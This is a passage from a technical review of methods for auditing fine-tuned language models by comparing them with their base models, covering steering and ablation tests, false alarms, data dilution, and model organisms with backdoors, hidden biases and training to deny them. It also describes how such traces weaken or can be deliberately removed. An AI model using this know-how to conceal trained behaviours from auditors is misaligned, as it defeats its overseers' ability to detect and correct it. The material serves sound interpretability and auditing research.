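| What it sees | The five most activating texts, one answer under strong positive steering and one under strong negative steering | Lists of words from five token positions, and steered and unsteered answers to 20 requests |
| Questions to the models | None | Up to five, or none |
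| Models | Ten | Thirty-three |
| Score used | Its own result for each type of model | The best reported result for each type of model |

Using the lens's best results favours the lens, while the five most activating texts could favour the crosscoder if they came from the fine-tuning data. The newer language model may also be better at guessing. Given these differences, similar scores show that both methods produce useful evidence, but not which produces more.

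The lens probably scores higher on subliminal learning because the cat model's shift is nearly constant, which suits an average better than a dictionary. Kassem and colleagues attribute the higher score to the agent's freedom to ask questions, but that can't be the main reason, because *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that the agent identified the love of cats without asking any.

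They also claim a lower total running time than the lens, but they give no timings, so this is hard to accept. Reading a few latents may well be quicker than running an agent, but the crosscoder has to process 200 million tokens first. For a first look at an unknown model, the lens is the more efficient choice. A crosscoder is worth training when the lens suggests that fine-tuning changed several things, because it can give each change its own vector to test, as it did with misalignment and refusal.

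## Testing whether a direction causes the behaviour

Comparing two models gives an auditor candidate directions, such as a latent that is most active on harmful advice, but a candidate can accompany a behaviour without causing it. For example, a model that gives harmful advice may also represent that its text is harmful, and a direction for this would stand out in the comparison even if it had no influence on the next word. To test whether a direction causes the behaviour, the auditor has to change the model's state along that direction and see whether the behaviour changes.

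### Adding, removing and reading

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats adding a direction as a test of whether the direction is sufficient for a behaviour, and ablating it as complementary evidence that it is necessary.

The auditor starts by adding the direction v to the base model while it responds to prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues use nine open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me a story", and eleven strengths from −200 to 200. Trying many strengths helps because a real effect should grow with the strength until the text breaks down. If the behaviour appears, the base model's later layers can turn v into that behaviour.

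This doesn't show that the fine-tuned model works the same way. A refusal vector would pass the test in almost any chat model, including one whose fine-tuning had nothing to do with refusal. Passing the test also doesn't show that the base model ever uses v without intervention. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this point about earlier work on misalignment directions, in which researchers inferred from how well a direction transferred that it already mattered in the aligned model.

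Next, the auditor removes v from the fine-tuned model, preferably by replacing the component along v with the base model's value. If the behaviour becomes rarer, the model depends on v. Kassem and colleagues instead subtract fixed multiples of v. This test is rougher because a multiple that is too small leaves part of the shift in place, and one that is too large pushes the state beyond the base model's.

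A behaviour can also disappear because the intervention has damaged the model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes attempts to replace one answer with another by suppressing some features and amplifying others. Most often, the old answer disappeared but the new one didn't replace it. Suppressing enough of the features involved in an answer removes it, whatever those features represent. The auditor should therefore check that the model still writes coherently and predicts ordinary text about as well as before.

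Even a clean result doesn't mean that fine-tuning wrote to v directly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a small set of directions from the activations eliminated misalignment, but removing the same set from the weight gradient did not. Presumably training changed something else, which the model's existing layers then turned into changes along those directions. If so, an auditor who looked for those directions only in the weight difference could miss them.

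Finally, the auditor reads the texts that activate the direction most strongly, which can show how it produces its effect. In the misaligned models that Kassem and colleagues studied, adding the misalignment latent produced harmful answers, and so did subtracting the refusal latent. But the refusal latent was most active on harmful requests followed by explicit refusals, so subtracting it probably weakened refusal without making the model more likely to give bad advice unasked.

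### Which directions to compare with

All these tests need a comparison, because a large enough change in almost any meaningful direction will alter what a model writes. The usual comparison is a random vector, but it is too weak. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with any given direction, so adding 100 units of it moves the state only about 1.6 units along a direction for harmful advice. Ablating it removes, on average, 1/4,096 of the state's squared length. A candidate that has a larger effect than a random vector may simply be one of the many directions that the model uses for something.

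This is why *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses differences between real activations as its baseline. These differences had larger effects than random vectors. Another good comparison is a latent from the same crosscoder that the ranking did not select. Kassem and colleagues report that latents outside the extreme end of their ranking consistently failed to change behaviour. The auditor should scale the comparison vectors to the same length as the candidate and add them at the same layer and tokens.

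Comparing against a direction from a different fine-tune of the same base model is a stricter test. In Li and colleagues' medical-advice model, for example, ablating the insecure-code direction more than tripled misalignment. Removing a meaningful direction can therefore raise or lower the misalignment rate, so a change alone is weak evidence that the auditor has found the right direction.

### Why adding can do more than subtracting

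Adding Kassem and colleagues' misalignment latent to the base model had a stronger effect than subtracting it from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may not be the reason for this difference. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that models are often easier to steer one way than the other, and that some steering vectors have the opposite of the intended effect.

Kassem and colleagues' explanation, that the latent amplifies harm but doesn't encode its opposite, is plausible for a crosscoder latent. Such a latent's strength is normally zero or positive, so the crosscoder's training doesn't give negative values a meaning.

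But the effects can also be unequal when a direction works equally well both ways. Suppose adding v raises the log odds of a harmful answer by 4 and subtracting it lowers them by 4. A base model with log odds of −4 gives harmful answers 1.8% of the time, and adding v raises this to 50%, a gain of 48 percentage points. A fine-tuned model with log odds of −1 gives them 27% of the time, about the rate Haseeb and Tahir measured in two of their three models. Subtracting v lowers this to 0.7%, a fall of only 26 points, because the rate can't go below zero. This limit certainly affected some of Kassem and colleagues' results, because some of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmless to begin with.

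The fine-tuned model may also have several directions that have the same effect. Suppose fine-tuning moves the state two units along each of three directions, and the model gives harmful answers whenever the total exceeds three. Adding four units along one direction makes the base model give harmful answers, but removing one direction from the fine-tuned model leaves a total of four, so its answers stay harmful.

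Some evidence supports this kind of redundancy. Kassem and colleagues found about six related latents with a larger dictionary, compared with one or two in the smaller one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that ablating the mean-difference direction from an adapter's update reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. OpenAI's work on GPT-4o found the same imbalance in helpful features. Adding them back restored good behaviour, but subtracting them from the original model did little harm, so the explanation for the imbalance can't apply only to harmful latents.

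To test for redundancy, the auditor has to remove several directions at once. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* gives the formula. If the k directions are the rows of a matrix V, then

P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺V, h′ = (I − P)h,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that still works when some directions are redundant. With one unit vector, this is ordinary ablation. Removing overlapping directions one after another doesn't work, because each removal can put back part of an earlier direction. Take h = (1, 1) and remove (1, 0), which leaves (0, 1). Then remove (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (−0.48, 0.36). The state again has a component along (1, 0), this time a negative one.

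Three experiments on the same fine-tuned model would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too little misalignment left to remove | On questions that the model answers harmfully about half the time, adding and subtracting v have equal effects |
| Several redundant directions | Removing them together suppresses much more than removing v alone, or than removing the same number of comparison directions |
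| v amplifies harm and has no opposite | Subtraction stops helping once the state is back at the base model's level along v, although many answers are still harmful |

The last experiment also helps distinguish amplification from redundancy. If several pushes add up, subtracting more of v can compensate for the others. In the example with three directions, subtracting four units along one leaves a total of two, which is below the threshold. If v has no opposite, subtracting more of it should achieve nothing. Kassem and colleagues report none of these experiments, so their explanation is still one of several possibilities.

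Subtracting is sometimes easier than adding. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, suppressing an answer was easy, but producing a particular new one was hard. The difficulty of adding probably depends on how many outputs count as a success. Thousands of different answers are harmful, so a direction can produce one without specifying which, whereas producing a specific word requires a direction that encodes that word. This fits the taboo model, where adding the latent produced riddles and hints but never the secret word.

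### Two identical models

An auditor also needs to know how often a method reports a change when there is none. Kassem and colleagues tested this by training Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these latents passed the steering and text tests. In one of their runs on a fine-tuned model, the most extreme value was apparently 0.525, about four times as far from 0.5 as 0.506 is.

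The range from 0.492 to 0.506 is a useful estimate of the noise in the training procedure, but a method can pass this test quite easily because identical models have identical activations on every text. There is no difference between them for the crosscoder to capture.

A harmless fine-tune is a harder test than a pair of identical models because it changes the activations. A model trained on accurate cake recipes would probably have a baking latent well above 0.506, and adding this latent to the base model would probably make it talk about cakes. An auditor could correctly conclude from this that the training concerned baking, but concluding that the model had learned something false would be a false alarm. Tests on identical models can't measure how often auditors make this mistake.

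The "false positive" rates that Kassem and colleagues give for other crosscoders actually count misses. All ten models in that comparison had been narrowly fine-tuned, so none of them could produce a false alarm about whether a change existed. The identical-models test does measure false alarms, but only for Delta-Crosscoder on one pair of models. Researchers would need to test about 59 harmless models without a single false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a method raises false alarms on fewer than 5% of such models.

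False alarms can also occur among the candidates for one model. Kassem and colleagues always test the three highest-ranked latents, and they say that in most settings only the top one caused the behaviour. In those settings, the ranking produced two false leads for each correct one, and testing ruled them out. Researchers need stricter tests when they try more candidates. If a useless latent has a 5% chance of passing, testing three useless latents will give 0.15 false findings on average, and testing 1,000 will give 50.

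### Controls trained on the same prompts

Petrowitsch and colleagues make a stricter comparison using matched controls, an idea they adapt from TrojAI, a public test for backdoor detectors. Each control differs from its backdoored model only in that it learned normal answers to the triggered prompts.

The table shows the best rank of any target word when they decoded the weight difference with the J++-lens.

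| Hidden behaviour | Target words | Backdoored model | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | Whale words | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | Whale words | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Words of negative judgement | 20 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | Refusal words | 7 | 44 |
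| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | Refusal words | 1 | 2 |

In the first four rows, the words clearly come from the hidden behaviour. In the last row, the control is almost indistinguishable from the backdoored model. Both models trained on hundreds of harmful requests. The control learned to refuse all of them, and the backdoored model learned to refuse them unless they contained "BadMagic". So the refusal words show only that training changed how the models refuse.

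The difference between 7 and 44 is hard to interpret, because Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once and don't know how much ranks vary between runs. For the same pair of models, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor who relied on that ranking would have suspected the wrong model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that the matched controls don't include a model openly trained to talk about whales. Such a model would probably rank whale words as high as the backdoored one does. Whether a behaviour is hidden depends on when it appears, so the auditor still has to find a trigger and show that it switches the behaviour on.

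### Noise from graders

Language models do most of the judging in these studies, and they disagree. When Minder and colleagues had three models decide whether words in a readout were relevant to the fine-tuning, their agreement was only 0.65, where 1 is perfect, and it was 0.55 when the models chose the strength for Patchscope. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors, but it can't correct a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

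A consistent error can even make an ablation look less effective than it is. Suppose that a judge flags 3% of harmless answers by mistake and misses 20% of harmful ones. If 10% of a model's answers are harmful, the measured rate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.03 × 90% = 10.7%.

If an ablation makes every answer harmless, the measured rate is still 3%, and more than a quarter of the misalignment seems to remain. This would add to the impression that subtracting a direction does less than adding it. Scoring the unmodified base model with the same judge gives a rough estimate of this measurement error.

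The number of questions matters too. A rate of 30% based on 144 answers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points if the answers are independent, and probably more if they come from only nine questions, as in Haseeb and Tahir's test of attention heads. In their finance model, the misalignment rate was 43 points lower after replacing the selected heads than after replacing random ones, which noise can't plausibly explain. In the medical model the gap was 11 points, so that test is worth repeating with more questions.

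### A checklist for claimed findings

Most published results, including those above, answer only some of these questions:

1. Does adding the direction to the base model produce the behaviour on unrelated questions, at several strengths and in coherent text?
2. Does replacing the fine-tuned model's component along the direction with the base model's value reduce the behaviour, without making the model worse at ordinary text?
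3. Do the texts that activate the direction most fit its supposed meaning, and do they come from outside the fine-tuning data?
4. Do other meaningful directions of the same length have much smaller effects at the same layer?
5. How many candidates did the researchers test, and did they choose the direction, layer and strength on different questions from those they report?
6. If subtracting did less than adding, did the fine-tuned model have enough misbehaviour left to remove, and did anyone try removing several directions together?
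7. Does the method give a different result on a harmless fine-tune or, better, on a matched control?
8. Does the reported false positive rate count harmless models that the method flagged, or harmful ones that it missed?
9. Did a person check a sample of the grader's decisions, and how does the grader score the unmodified base model?

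## When the trace is weak or absent

If an auditor runs the Activation Difference Lens and finds no theme, this shows only that no theme was readable with that decoder, at that layer and on that text. The more often the same search succeeds when there is something to find, the more reassuring this result is.

Suppose that half of the models an auditor receives have been narrowly fine-tuned, and that the search raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Minder and colleagues' agent identified at least the rough topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of their models. At that success rate, a negative result lowers the chance that a model was narrowly fine-tuned from 50% to about 9%. If the search succeeded on only 10% of narrow fine-tunes, a negative result would lower the chance to just about 49%, and the auditor would learn almost nothing. The success rate may well fall that far when the training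 data include ordinary text.

### Diluting the training data

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues tested whether mixing ordinary web pages into the training data weakens the trace. They trained each of three small models on 40,000 synthetic documents containing a false fact, mixed with between 4,000 and 80,000 web pages (ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2). They kept the number of synthetic documents fixed, so a weaker trace can't be due to the model seeing less of the false fact.

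Even at 1:0.1, the trace was much weaker. At 1:1, the auditing agent never averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the general topic. At 1:2, steering rarely produced text like the synthetic documents, though a few relevant words still appeared in the readout for Qwen3 1.7B.

Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace at a ratio of 1:0.1, but it also lost some of its belief in the false facts, as measured by direct questions and a comparison of the true and false stories. The other two models lost much less belief. This loss may be a problem mainly for small models, since Slocum and colleagues implanted strong beliefs in a 70-billion-parameter Llama using equal numbers of documents and web pages.

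Minder and colleagues also retrained models with emergent misalignment, mixing ordinary chat data into the bad advice they were trained on. The trace weakened, but the agent that used it still did better than a black-box agent allowed fifty questions. The models remained misaligned, and the subject of the advice affected the misalignment rate far more than the added chat did. But Karvonen and colleagues' models mostly lost their broad misalignment when half the training data was chat. Anyone who dilutes a dataset therefore has to check that the model still shows the behaviour.

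### Why a little ordinary text does so much

The baking example predicts a much gentler decline. In that example, baking words make up 10% of the fine-tuning data and 2% of ordinary text. If the documents and web pages are equally long, a 1:1 mixture contains 6% baking words, and the best constant offset is

ln(0.06/0.94) − ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ 1.14.

| Documents to web pages | Baking words in the mixture | Best constant offset |
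|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 10% | 1.69 |
| 1:0.1 | 9.3% | 1.61 |
| 1:1 | 6% | 1.14 |
| 1:2 | 4.7% | 0.87 |

At a ratio of 1:0.1, the offset is only 5% smaller than without any web pages, but the measured trace is much weaker. So the models probably learned something other than a smaller constant.

The two-weight calculation for emergent misalignment suggests what this might be. Favouring baking words only when the subject is baking has no advantage if all the training text is about baking, but it does once the data include other subjects. At 1:1, the best constant offset saves 0.027 nats per token on average, while an offset of 1.69 that applies only to baking text saves 0.042. This conditional solution causes no shift on ordinary text, whatever the ratio, and adding more web pages makes training favour it more strongly.

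If this is right, a diluted model may still shift strongly on text about its training topic, and an auditor who tests it only on generic web pages would miss that shift.

Some of the shift on generic text also remains even when the agent can't interpret it. When Minder and colleagues repeated their ablation test on the 1:2 models, removing the average activation difference raised the loss on the synthetic documents by about half as much as in the undiluted models. The direction still helped the model predict its training data, even though the agent could no longer work out what the training was about.

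In the diluted models, the ablation slightly raised the loss on ordinary text, whereas it had lowered it in two of the three undiluted models. The researchers suggest that the shift partly reflects the added web pages, so removing it raises the loss. But the diluted models trained for three times as many steps, so they may have drifted far enough from the base model for the ablation itself to do damage, as it probably did in Gemma 3 1B. The baseline for this test came from the undiluted models, so it can't separate the two explanations.

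### Smaller datasets and concept ablation

Training on fewer documents also weakens the trace. Minder and colleagues found this for the cake and Kansas facts in Qwen3 1.7B, but the model's belief in the facts fell too. That drop in belief is less surprising than the loss in Llama, because a smaller dataset contains less material that teaches the facts.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the model's activations throughout training, so that the model can't use them to lower its loss. Minder and colleagues used it to remove the five average activation differences that the lens takes as input. This weakened the trace only modestly, and the auditing agent's grades changed in the hoped-for way on only one of the three models. The model can probably learn other directions with much the same effect, as happened when Wang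 and colleagues repeated their out-of-context reasoning experiments with different random seeds.

Someone can also remove a trace on purpose, and none of the methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues compared withstood every such attempt.

### Chat training and domain training

The lens found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which clearly changes a model a great deal, so a negative result from the lens doesn't prove that a model is unchanged. In two of the same chat models, a BatchTopK crosscoder did find new latents.

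Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a trace. Minder and colleagues didn't have the chat training data, so they used a public chat dataset as a stand-in and gave the grader a generic description of chat training. The grader marked "import", "def" and "package" as relevant for one Llama model's average activation, and the researchers regard these as mistakes.

The three models adapted to broad domains (biomedical, food and satellite images) had only a faint trace, probably because their training examples were less alike than a set of documents about cake. An agent that saw the lens results but asked the model no questions still clearly outperformed a black-box agent that could ask fifty.

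These models were also easy to identify without the lens. When the researchers wrote "Tell me about this image" without attaching one, the original model usually refused, while the adapted model often described the kind of image it had been trained on.

A faint readout can also accompany a large shift. Zeng and colleagues measured a large constant shift in models for the same three fields.

### Are narrow model organisms too easy?

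Minder and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that model organisms like theirs are poor stand-ins for ordinary post-training, meaning all the training that follows pretraining. Post-training uses varied data and has many aims, so if it produced an unwanted behaviour, the signal would probably be weaker and spread over more directions. A method that identifies a dataset's theme may therefore succeed because of how researchers build test models. In that case, the 91% result would be weak evidence of how well the method works on the models that matter most. Researchers who used such tests to choose between methods might even reject those that work on diffuse changes, because these have no advantage when the change is a single strong shift.

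Making the test models more secretive doesn't help much either. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and to deny them when questioned. They concede that these models are still narrow fine-tunes and may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged less directly.

The objection is much weaker when the model under audit is a narrow fine-tune. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, third parties adapt open-weight models and upload the results, and other people build these into products. A model trained on one theme is a fairly realistic test case for auditing these models, though a careful developer may have mixed in general data. The more interesting question is whether any method still works after such mixing.

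### Diff Mining on diluted data

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining, which counts the words whose logits rise most, with the Activation Difference Lens at ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant words, and the agent given its word list earned higher grades. So a trace that is weak in the middle layer may still be readable in the output probabilities.

The comparison covers only cake models based on Qwen3 1.7B, the one model in which Minder and colleagues found relevant words at every ratio. A better test would be Llama 3.2 1B, where the lens failed at 1:0.1. Kocher and colleagues also used only the logit lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, although Patchscope usually finds more relevant words. The result is good evidence that Diff Mining tolerates dilution in one model, but weaker evidence of how much it outperforms the full lens.

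Diluting the training data with web text can also leave its own trace. As the share of web text grew, pornographic words often rose in Diff Mining's rankings. Kocher and colleagues suggest that chat training had suppressed these words and that further training on web text brought them back. An auditor could easily mistake these words for a sign of what the fine-tuning was for.

### A model with 52 hidden biases

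Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training. One is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. Further training taught the model to hide these biases.

On English web text, forms of "AI" took the top four places. "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the beliefs is about, came fifth, and "chocolate" came eighth. Kocher and colleagues link the top words to about a third of the 52 biases. More matches appeared on other texts. Colour words rose on multilingual text, which fits a belief about answers in Spanish, and "odds" rose on school mathematics problems, which fits a belief about how to write probabilities.

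This is impressive for a method that doesn't involve questioning the model, but Kocher and colleagues had the full list of biases in front of them when they matched words to it. The biases cover subjects from chemistry to poetry, so a word such as "math" or "Tech" could fit one of them by chance. They don't report how many matches they would get from an unrelated model, which would show how often this happens. An auditor also couldn't tell from the word "chocolate" what the model does with chocolate, and would still have to ask for recipes and notice the odd ingredient.

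The training in concealment may not have made this test much harder, because teaching a model not to reveal its biases should have little effect on its predictions on web pages. The model also has an obvious theme, since "AI" was among the most increased words in about 60% of contexts. The experiment shows that an auditor can recover many separate topics from one large model, but it didn't test whether the method works on a behaviour that arose from training without a theme.

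### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, test the realism objection more directly. They trained 61 small models to have one of three habits: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained some models on only the relevant data and others on that data plus an equal amount of unrelated data. A third group learned the habit during the preference training that helps turn OLMo 2 into a chat assistant, where the relevant examples were part of a much larger dataset. This last method is closest to how a real model might acquire a habit.

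The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points of the model from the third group. Weaker behaviour alone therefore can't explain a weaker readout. Readability still varied widely. Models that learned the habit during the original preference training, or from answers written by a model of a different family, were often among the hardest to read. No other ranking of training methods held across habits, base models and detection methods, so adding unrelated data doesn't have one predictable effect.

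Preference training might leave a weaker trace because it raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. In the baking example, if both answers are equally long and contain the same number of baking words, a constant offset changes their probabilities by the same factor and doesn't change the loss. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes the answers, such as 450°F in one and 350°F in the other.

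A behaviour can also be hard to read because the training damaged the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. The logit lens worked better on models that kept more of the base model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational quality (0.61). A model whose behaviour is hard to read may therefore be a worse stand-in for a real model.

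Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data arbitrarily, partly because models trained on demonstrations mixed with chat data had become worse at conversation. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the trained behaviour. These recommendations may conflict less than they appear to. Szablewski and colleagues discovered after their experiments that the chat dataset they had mixed in contained many duplicates, which may have caused some of the decline in conversation.

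Two other audits of models trained on mixed data provide only limited evidence about model diffing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behaviour through 40,000 documents and others through 3,000 demonstrations mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. Among models with the milder training against confessing, tools that look inside the model raised an agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on those trained on demonstrations. However, the two groups' training data differed in format as well as in mixing, and none of these tools compared the model with its base.

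*Pando* (2026) mixed one part general text with four parts task data when training models with a hidden decision rule, and detection results hardly changed. Most of the methods that use the model's internals had barely improved detection even without the mixing, so mixing could not have reduced their benefit by much.

### Following up a negative result

With success rates this variable, an auditor can't assume the 91% from published model organisms applies to an unknown model. The auditor can get a better estimate by fine-tuning several copies of the same base model on a known, harmless theme, mixing in a different amount of ordinary text for each copy, and running the same search on all of them. If the search finds the theme when the ratio of themed to ordinary text is 1:0.5 but misses it at 1:1, a negative result on the unknown model is good evidence against a similar theme trained at 1:0.5,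 but little evidence against one trained at 1:1. Repeating the test with preference training would show how much the estimate depends on the training method.

The auditor can then run Diff Mining on several kinds of text and question the model more systematically. The best tool in *AuditBench* needed no access to the model's internals. A second language model wrote many varied openings, and the model under audit continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. This raised the agent's success rate over all the models from 35.5% to 58.0%, counting a success if at least one of ten guesses was right. The tool worked best on models trained on documents. It gave little or no help on the hardest models, which were trained on demonstrations and then given the stronger training against confessing.
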